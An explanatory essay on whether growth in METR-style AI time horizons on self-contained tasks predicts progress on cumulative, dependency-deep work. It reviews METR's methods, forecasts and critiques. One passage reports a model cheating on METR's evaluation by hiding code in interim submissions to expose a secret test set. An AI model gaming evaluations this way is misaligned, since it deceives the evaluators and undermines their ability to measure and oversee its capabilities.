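# Whether gains on short, self-contained tasks predict how language models will do on cumulative work

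## Self-contained tasks, cumulative tasks and the question of extrapolation

A common measure of progress in language models is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The research organisation METR has found that this length grows roughly exponentially from one generation of models to the next, and forecasters extend the curve to estimate when models will manage weeks or months of work. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes most of the tasks behind such curves as "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified". He points out that tasks in real workplaces often connect to other tasks and that their goals may change along the way. Whether progress on self-contained tasks predicts progress on this kind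 of work is disputed, and the forecast dates depend on the answer.

Two projects that would each take a skilled person 64 hours can differ in how much each hour's work depends on the hours before it. One project might be to fix 64 unrelated bugs, each in a different program and each taking an hour. Another might be to learn an unfamiliar field, such as a branch of mathematics, well enough to add a small result to it. The bugs could be split among 64 programmers and fixed in an hour, but 64 newcomers could not learn the field in an hour, because no one can understand the work of hour 40 without having done the earlier hours. Mistakes in the second project can also affect later work. A programmer who fails to fix one bug can still fix the next, while a newcomer who misreads a basic definition may build everything else on the misreading without noticing.

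Each bug is a self-contained task, one that a skilled person can do from the brief and general knowledge, without any history on the project. Learning the field and extending it is a cumulative task, whose later stages require understanding or results from earlier ones. The two projects differ in dependency depth, the number of stages that must be mastered in sequence, each building on the last, to finish the task. The bug list has a depth of one, however many bugs it contains. The mathematics project might have a depth of about ten. Dividing a project into stages takes judgement, so the count is more useful for comparing projects than as a measurement.

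People sometimes informally call self-contained work "horizontal" and cumulative work "vertical". The psychology of learning has an older version of this distinction. In the early 1960s Robert Gagné distinguished lateral transfer, in which a learner applies old learning in a new setting of similar complexity, from vertical transfer, in which simple skills make complex ones in the same domain learnable. He hypothesized that nobody masters a complex skill without first mastering its elements. *Le transfert des apprentissages et la réforme de l'éducation au Québec* (Péladeau, Forget and Gagné, 2005; a different Gagné) reviews the evidence for such hierarchies. In one experiment, preschool children never acquired "smaller" or "larger" before the concept of equality, whatever order the lessons came in. In others, the strongest pupils could skip the preliminary lessons and start on the complex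 material, which sometimes saved time, but they succeeded only after picking up the missing elements along the way. A dependency therefore determines what a learner must master first, but not how long that takes or whether anyone has to teach it separately.

### Length is not depth

Length and dependency depth can vary independently. Checking several thousand invoices for arithmetic errors takes weeks but has a depth of one. A logic puzzle may take an hour but have a depth of six, if the solver must work out a rule about an invented operation, then a second rule that follows from the first, and so on through six steps. A trend in task length is evidence about depth only to the extent that the longer tasks in the test set are also deeper.

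Similar confusions are common in the technical literature. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on models that carry out long tasks, separates three properties that researchers often lump together: how many steps a task requires, how much text a model can attend to at once, and whether information persists in the system between steps or sessions. Any of these can change without the others. Even the survey's careful definition of a task's horizon, as the number of sequential decisions or actions the task requires, counts steps rather than dependencies. By that definition, the 64 bugs would have a very long horizon if someone assigned them as a single job.

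What accumulates also matters. In some cumulative tasks it is mainly results, such as a data set that one stage cleans and the next analyses, and a file can hold everything the next worker needs. In others it is understanding, such as a sense of which approaches are hopeless and why, which people find much harder to write down. Depth also depends on the worker. A specialist in the branch of mathematics might find the same small result in an afternoon, because she worked through most of the stages years ago. A model trained on the field's textbooks may likewise start with most of the stages done. The hard cases for a model are those whose early stages are not in any textbook.

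A few terms help describe where a model could keep what it has built up. The weights are the numbers inside a model that are set in training and normally stay fixed during use. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at once, including the brief, its notes and its own earlier output. In-context learning is improvement that comes from material in that window, with the weights unchanged. For example, a model might read the manual for an obscure programming language and then write a program in it. Continual learning is learning that happens during use and lasts, though some writers reserve the term for changes to the weights. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, files, notes and ways to manage its context window. According to Chen and colleagues, the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

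### The case for carrying the trend over, and the case against

Those who would extend the trend to cumulative work argue that the gains on short tasks come from a general ability. To fix a bug in an unfamiliar program, a model has to navigate the code, work out how the parts interact, test a guess and drop it if it fails. A person learning a new field does much the same for longer. The 64 hours of mathematics also consist of short pieces of work, such as reading a section, trying an exercise, finding the mistake and writing a note. On this view, if a model gets better at all of these and its harness keeps the notes, it should eventually be able to complete the whole project.

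In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) gave an early and influential version of this idea, proposing to treat artificial general intelligence as a matter of degree. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t for the task. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short passage, a one-day AGI would have to review a scientific paper, and a one-month AGI would have to become proficient in new fields. Ngo judged the systems of the time to be one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs. His scale stops at one year because, he argued, people can almost always split longer projects into subtasks that do not require the full context. In the discussion below the post, he made a very haphazard guess that t would increase tenfold every 18 months, or double about every five and a half months.

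One commenter there expected faster progress. He argued that once systems were really good at all tasks of 2,000 seconds, they would generalise quickly to much longer ones with a bit more scaling and tuning. He thought developers could train mostly on short tasks and add a little practice on long ones, while others thought competence at long tasks would take a great deal of long-task training. He estimated the computation required at something like 10^29 operations on his view and 10^36 on theirs, ten million times as much.

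That disagreement goes back to a 2020 forecast of when training a transformative AI system might become affordable. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to a system makes it better or worse. Her formula multiplies the computation a model uses per second of running time by the number of seconds in one effective horizon and the number of horizons that training requires. The computation needed for training therefore rises in direct proportion to the horizon length. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations depending on the value chosen. A year has about 32 million seconds, so this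 one variable could produce a gap that wide.

Cotra's horizon is a property of the learning problem and differs from METR's time horizon, but she too separated work that short-horizon training could cover from work that it might not. She expected models trained with short horizons to automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable labour. Her main example was customer service, because a good reply to a caller mostly depends on what the caller has just said. She also thought that a transformative system might need abilities that natural selection had shaped over generations lasting many years, and that training with short feedback might never produce them.

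Critics of the extrapolation give that possibility more weight. They can argue that a self-contained task, by construction, requires only knowledge found in the brief or in the worker's general education, so a test made up of such tasks cannot measure whether a model can build knowledge that neither supplies. A model could in principle score 100% on the test and still be unable to get past the second stage of the mathematics project. The fact that the project consists of short pieces does little to answer this objection, because a model needs the understanding built up during the project to choose the next piece and to see what the last one meant.

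Another commenter under Ngo's post gave a concrete example of the objection. He had once spent a month or two on the early design of an unusual type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end he had developed many concepts specific to that device, and if someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the consequences, even though the question had never come up before. He argued that the capability that mattered was the one he had used over the preceding weeks to develop those concepts, for a device with no close analogue on the internet. He doubted that text in the context window could replace this kind of learning, and said that no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3, its much more capable successor.

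He then compared two jobs that might each take a person a month. He thought summarising a 10,000-page book was nearly within reach of the models of 2023, if not already possible, but that a month of original lidar research was "forever beyond" language models without new algorithmic breakthroughs. Ngo replied that he did not expect models to master all one-month tasks at the same time, only closer together than one would otherwise think, and that the kind of summary an expert would produce in a month also explores a rich structure of concepts. The reply is fair, and it shows how hard it is to find a long task with no depth. But it leaves open how much closer together models would master the two jobs, which a forecaster needs to know.

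A different commenter objected to the top of the ladder, arguing that gaining expertise, in surgery or higher mathematics for instance, takes people more than a year and does not obviously break down into separate subtasks. A system that could work in every existing profession but not learn a new one would still leave work for humans.

### A lag, a slower rate or a ceiling

The two camps may agree that models will improve at cumulative work and disagree only about how that improvement relates to the measured trend. Three simple relations cover most of the possibilities. Suppose, for illustration, the horizon on self-contained tasks is one hour today and doubles every four months. After t months it is 2^(t/4) hours, so it reaches a working month of 160 hours after 7.3 doublings, or about 29 months.

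If the lag is constant, the horizon on cumulative tasks is always the same fraction of the horizon on self-contained tasks. If it is 16 times shorter, it starts at just under four minutes. Sixteen is four doublings, and each takes four months, so it reaches every milestone 16 months late. Someone who confused the two kinds of task would be wrong by that much whether the milestone was a day of work or a decade. A forecaster who believes in a general ability therefore need not worry about a large gap in present ability.

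If the cumulative horizon doubles more slowly than the self-contained one, the delay between them keeps growing. Suppose both start at one hour but the cumulative horizon doubles every eight months. It then takes about 59 months to reach 160 hours, about 30 months longer than the self-contained horizon. It takes about 88 months to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, about 44 months longer than the self-contained horizon.

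If cumulative ability rises for a while and then stops at a ceiling of, say, 40 hours, extrapolating the trend can't give a date for 160 hours, however precisely anyone measures the doubling time. That date would depend on when somebody found a different method, which a curve fitted to the old method can't predict.

| Horizon | After 16 months | Time to reach 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained tasks | 16 hours | 29 months |
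| Cumulative tasks, constant 16-fold lag | 1 hour | 45 months |
| Cumulative tasks, half the rate | 4 hours | 59 months |
| Cumulative tasks, full rate up to a ceiling of 40 hours | 16 hours | never by this route |

These relations can be combined, and measurements from a single date will not distinguish them. At month 32 in this example, the self-contained horizon is 256 hours and the cumulative horizon is 16 hours, a 16-fold gap, under both the constant lag and the half rate. Yet a cumulative horizon of one working month would be 13 months away under the constant lag and 27 under the half rate. Only measurements of both kinds of task at several dates would show which relation holds. A ceiling is even harder to detect in advance, because a sharp one at 40 hours would not show up in the data until month 21.

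## How time-horizon forecasts are made

The horizon on self-contained tasks has the longer record of measurements, most of it from METR. The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor basis for long forecasts because models soon reach the top of each test, and nobody has built tests hard enough for the models of 2035. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that METR got around this by finding a way to compare scores from different tests. METR measures each task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. This measure fitted what METR had seen of AI agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete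 Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

### From test runs to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for the original measurement, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest are 66 "software atomic actions" (SWAA), which take a person 1 to 30 seconds. In one, the worker picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 tasks come from HCAST and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take between a minute and 30 hours. In a 56-minute example, the worker infers from samples how one data format maps to another and writes a script to convert it. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are 8-hour machine-learning research problems. In one of them, someone has scrambled a model's embeddings,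 the lists of numbers that represent words, and the worker has to restore as much of the model's performance as possible.

METR then timed professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, as they did the tasks, and paid them bonuses for success and speed. It took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 HCAST tasks themselves. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the hard tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed longest tend to give up. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to these professionals, they got a human time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid for up to 8 hours per task. They attributed this to a payment scheme that rewarded quick guesses and early exits.

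Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores the result. Where the score is continuous, METR sets a threshold at roughly human performance and counts everything above it as a success. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The formula means that the odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal (h/t)^β. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so the model succeeds half the time. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks so that, for instance, a batch of crossword puzzles doesn't dominate. It then plots the logarithm of h against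 each model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model attempts tasks lasting 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes, with 18 attempts at each length, and succeeds 16, 12, 6 and 2 times respectively. The odds of success are then 8, 2, 1/2 and 1/8. They fall fourfold whenever the length grows fourfold, so β is 1. The model's 50% horizon, where the odds are 1, is 32 minutes, even though the test contains no 32-minute task. Its 80% horizon, where the odds are 4, is 8 minutes. If a model released a year later has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes, the horizon has doubled twice, or once every six months. At that rate, reaching a working month of 167 hours would take another 6.3 doublings, or about 38 months.

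The estimate becomes less reliable when a model succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks in the test. Suppose a third model succeeds in 12 of its 18 attempts at the 256-minute tasks, the longest available. Its 50% point now lies beyond the range of the test, so the estimate depends on the slope, β. The horizon is about 8.5 hours if β is 1 and about 17 hours if β is 0.5. The slope comes largely from shorter tasks, so a few careless mistakes on easy problems can flatten the curve and *raise* the estimated horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the estimated horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9 when its results on all tasks under 15 minutes were replaced with perfect scores.

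### The trend and the top of the scale

In the 2025 paper, the horizon rises from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling every 207 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted the growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models. An easy sample of tasks inflates every model's horizon together and barely changes the growth rate. Their central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, or around 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued.

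METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks and raised the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time hardly changed, but recent growth looked faster, partly because the new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The estimate for GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

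| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days |

The starting year greatly affects the estimated growth rate. A doubling time of 131 days multiplies the horizon by about 7 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17. The post *METR Time Horizons* gave a rate of roughly tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was a sizable share of computing spending and could no longer grow so fast.

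In March 2026 METR found that its fitting procedure had mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made all the curves too shallow. Correcting this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, and Lee gives its confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and put a warning on its chart. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

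The next attempt shows how poorly the test then measured the best models. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one case it hid code in its interim submissions to expose a secret set of tests. Counting cheating attempts as failures, METR's usual rule, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. Since 11.3 and 270 hours are about four and a half doublings apart, the scoring rule alone could move this model more than a year along the trend.

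METR extended the scale in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite also contains open-ended work. Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures of judgement need not be failures at deep tasks, although knowing which evaluation METR would find useful probably takes some familiarity with what it has already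 tried.

### How much rests on a few long tasks

The post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between 1 and 4 hours, a range for which the original data contained just 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that the measurements were noisy and easy to game but that the exponential growth was hard to dispute. In the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of the paper explained that good tasks are expensive and that METR had made about as few as it could while keeping acceptable error bars.

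Horizon estimates remained uncertain even after METR added more long tasks. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest. Its analysis in March suggested that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The estimated lengths of the very longest tasks are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. A few tasks can also change a model's horizon substantially. Excluding the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 7, almost entirely because of its high scores on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

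Errors of this size are tolerable in a forecast that runs over many years. Twelve doublings separate GPT-2 from o3, and a factor-of-two error in the last measurement adds or removes one. Such errors distort claims about recent months much more. Suppose the horizon seems to double six times in 24 months, but METR has overestimated the length of the long tasks by a factor of two. Correcting this halves the horizons of the late models but doesn't change those of the early models, which fail the long tasks anyway. That leaves five doublings, so the true doubling time is 4.8 months rather than 4. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* likewise argues that the trend is visible over several years, but that the confidence intervals of successive models overlap too much to show what happened over a few months.

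METR has also tried a measure that does not need ever longer tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and a model would achieve the same improvement. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two over 82 successive records, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed cost people about $2,500. It had six AI models start from a late record, with up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest resembles cumulative work more closely than most of METR's tasks do, because each record builds on earlier ones, but the models started with those earlier results and had to find only the next step.

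### What counts as a long task

METR wants tasks to be coherent units that nobody could trivially split among several workers. It counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Fixing the 64 unrelated bugs would not count as one long task either. METR's example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand. This counts in favour of the extrapolation, since the longer tasks do require a model to build on its own earlier work.

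A task can be hard to split, however, without being deep. One of the 8-hour tasks is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies 30-fold by writing custom code for a graphics processor. Several programmers could not easily share the job. But one who already knows how to program graphics processors starts with nearly all the necessary concepts and spends much of the day writing, timing and revising. The dependency depth might be three: understand the program, find why it is slow, then rewrite the slow parts. An 8-hour course in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics could be much deeper, but both would be at the same point on METR's horizontal axis.

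Human completion times also include work that models don't need to do. METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant facts, such as how to forward a network port. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25% to 75% of the time. A model that has the relevant facts in its weights can skip much of the looking up, so part of the growth in horizons may reflect better recall of common programming knowledge.

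The remaining rules limit how much project knowledge a task can require. The instructions are precise, the starting materials come with the task, and a program checks the result. METR also checked that people could complete every task with the materials provided. A competent person new to the task can therefore gain the understanding it requires within the time it takes, usually a day or less in the original suite. Kwa and colleagues said their tasks need far less context than typical tasks in the middle of a larger project. METR therefore compares a model with a two-hour horizon to a new hire or freelancer working for two hours, not to someone who already knows the project.

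"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" forecasts when AI systems will reach a one-month time horizon. METR chose a month partly because new employees begin to complete their onboarding around then, and suggested that a system with that horizon might acquire context as an employee does and so manage high-context work too. Critics of extrapolation reject this inference, and month-long tasks would not test it if they could also be done from a brief. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a later METR note that all METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human tasks require collaboration. He added that because no tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person, METR could not say what a three-year horizon would mean.

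### Scholl's objections

Adam Scholl (2025), in *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, doubted that the trend could help predict when transformative AI will arrive. Among other objections, he saw no reason to expect hours to measure computational, scientific and interpersonal difficulty on a common scale. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Scholl also could not see how a longer time horizon would account for Isaac Newton's unusual productivity.

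The evidence is mixed on whether human time is a good unit for how hard a task is for models. In METR's own task suite, human time predicts average model success well, with an R² of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect prediction). On SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs. The METR author who reported this said he still did not know why.

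One commenter under Scholl's post argued that time measures something real, because longer problems generally require more search and keeping a more detailed picture of the situation in mind. He thought an Arctic voyage was a bad comparison because so much of it is repetitive. But he added that a task may also require learning along the way, which its length would not adequately capture.

Another commenter compared the trend to scaling laws, the empirical relations by which a language model's prediction error falls as developers add computing power and data. Lower prediction error goes with better performance on many practical tasks, though nobody can derive from first principles why it should. On this view, the trend can be used without a theory of difficulty as long as it has a good record, and the objection about units does not affect its predictive accuracy. Scholl replied that scaling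 laws had more evidence behind them, and that it was unclear how even they should constrain forecasts of dates.

The comparison answers the objection about units better than it supports the extrapolation. A forecast that models will complete week-long software tasks by a certain date can come true whether or not hours measure difficulty in general. But METR's record contains only tasks that can be done from a brief, so it is evidence about that kind of task. The record also doesn't show that ability itself grows exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that such a claim needs a scale on which each unit represents the same improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI. According to Lewis, benchmark scores may show which model is better without showing how much better.

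Scholl also objects to how the tasks are selected. Anyone who writes an automatically scored task must already know what would count as a solution, and often how to measure progress towards one. Many important problems are hard because nobody knows either of these things. Developers can also train models on whatever has clear success criteria, so Scholl expected models to be unusually good at tasks that can be made into benchmarks. METR's author largely agrees. He wrote that anything a program can grade can also serve as a training environment, and that a test would have to be more realistic than the companies' training environments to avoid overestimating real-world performance at all. Naam makes a similar complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons on real work.

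### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues had tried to estimate how much such differences matter by rating the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether the situation was novel, resources were limited or the environment changed on its own. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no plateau on the messier ones. A constant lag, the most favourable of the three relations for a forecaster, would produce this pattern.

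In the thread, the commenter who had invoked scaling laws concluded that messiness lowers performance at a given date but doesn't change the trend. Another reader thought the result was weak because METR's suite has no very messy tasks. Comparing clean tasks with slightly messy ones may miss a slowdown that appears only on messier tasks. Scholl added that real problems often require novel thoughts, which he did not believe the messiness factors captured. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

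The messiness result leaves a further gap for cumulative work, because messiness and depth are different properties. Answering a pile of vague customer emails is messy but shallow, while working through a textbook of definitions and proofs is tidy but deep. The equal trends on messier and cleaner tasks therefore show that messiness did not slow progress. Testing whether depth does would require rating the tasks by how many stages depend on one another and running the same comparison. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. The reader who had found the messiness result weak took this as a small sign that doubling times of a few months are common, and as almost no evidence about when models will be able to do new science.

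### Faster than exponential?

Under exponential growth, each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the one before, but some forecasters expect the doublings to speed up. Their main argument is that an artificial general intelligence could do tasks of any length that people can, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. If such a system is coming, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. METR's author calls this a good argument. However, the argument is circular when used to support extrapolating to cumulative work, because it assumes that models will eventually master the longest and deepest tasks, which critics dispute.

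Growth with a constant doubling time and growth with a shrinking one look alike at first. Suppose the horizon is 10 hours and the next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches 160 hours after 16 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it gets there after just under 14 months, a difference well within METR's error bars. By month 40, the horizon would be 10,240 hours, or about five working years, on the steady trend and infinite on the accelerating one. Long forecasts therefore depend heavily on how the doubling time changes, which nobody can yet measure well. In the AI Futures Project's model, according to METR's author, plausible values for the change in doubling difficulty put the arrival of an automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

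METR found that an exponential fitted time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The shorter doubling times since then could mean continuous acceleration, or a single step up to a faster exponential around 2024. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, and a reader took this as strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which predicted a horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. On METR's figures, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February 2026, so that curve did rise too fast, though a gentler acceleration would still fit the data.

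AI systems now do part of the research that improves them, which may keep progress accelerating. METR looked for this effect at one leading developer in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from its own AI. The estimate covers tasks that are easy to measure, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

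The public trend shows no clear sign of a steadily shrinking doubling time. The 3.6 months reported in November is about 110 days, which falls between the 89 days that METR found for models since 2024 and the 131 days for models since 2023. The suites differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest a fast exponential more than an accelerating one. One commenter under Scholl's post had computed horizons for software tasks that involve more context and found preliminary signs that growth was already tapering off. He was quite uncertain about it, and another reader attributed it to noise. If the result held up, a slower trend on tasks that depend more on knowledge of the project would be the kind of evidence the critics need.

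## Whether gains on short problems have carried over to other work

Results on other benchmarks, like those on METR's tasks, are evidence that models have a general ability. A new model that beats its predecessor on one benchmark usually does better on most others too, even where the questions have little in common. Some of the gain therefore seems likely to carry over to untested work. How much to expect depends on how closely that work resembles the tests.

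### One score from many benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI has turned this pattern into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score to expect from a model on a benchmark:

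expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the S-shaped function that METR also uses. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

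The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI one of 0.21. A model whose general capability rises from 140 to 150 on the index should improve from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. To predict performance on cumulative work from the index, a forecaster would need to know that work's difficulty and slope. With a higher difficulty, models would reach a given score later, and with a shallower slope, they would improve more slowly once they started.

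Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method on 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. They gave it no information about release dates or computing power, yet the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line over time. They then checked the scores against METR's time horizons. After fitting a line to about 60% of the models in METR's data, they used it to predict the rest and got an R² of 0.85. On their original scale, the relation is:

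time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5 scores 2.65 on that scale, which gives a horizon of about 181 minutes, between METR's original estimate and its later one. Since the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, the formula implies horizons grow about 7.6-fold a year, or double about every four months. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

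This strongly supports a general ability, because many of the benchmarks consist of short questions and METR's tasks can take hours. But capability scores and time horizons have both risen over time, and any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated. A stricter test would compare models released in the same few months to see whether those with higher capability scores also have longer time horizons.

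Some single benchmarks predicted horizons poorly even on the looser test. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median R² for a single benchmark was 0.62. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it was negative, so guessing the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. Small samples may explain some of this. Specialisation probably explains some too, since Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things, and accept that one number cannot fully describe a model.

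Lewis compares the index to IQ and argues that it measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks. He also points out that benchmarks are not independent of the models, so an acceleration in both the index and METR's horizons may come from a shared measurement error. For example, if developers began training harder on benchmark-like tasks in 2024, both measures would rise faster, and their agreement would be weak evidence about other work.

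### Predicting success question by question

A second approach gives each model a profile of abilities instead of a single score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (Nature, April 2026), introduced a method for this called ADeLe. GPT-4o rated more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. An arithmetic exercise, for example, would get a low rating for quantitative reasoning, and an Olympiad proof a high one. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the ratings run from 0 to 5, and a model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

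The researchers then trained a program to predict from these ratings whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes the result as a way to predict success even on tasks that a model has never encountered. Microsoft puts the accuracy at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. However, the paper's supplement reports the 0.881 for GPT-4o as an AUROC, not the share of correct predictions. An AUROC is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen question that it got wrong. The figure is for new questions from tasks that the program had already seen.

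The supplement also reports tests of several variants of the program on types of task and whole benchmarks that were missing from its training data. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Information given to the predictor | New questions, familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings, plus which model is answering | 0.838 | 0.812 | 0.735 |
| The six most informative ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
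| Only how unusual, long and guessable the question is | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

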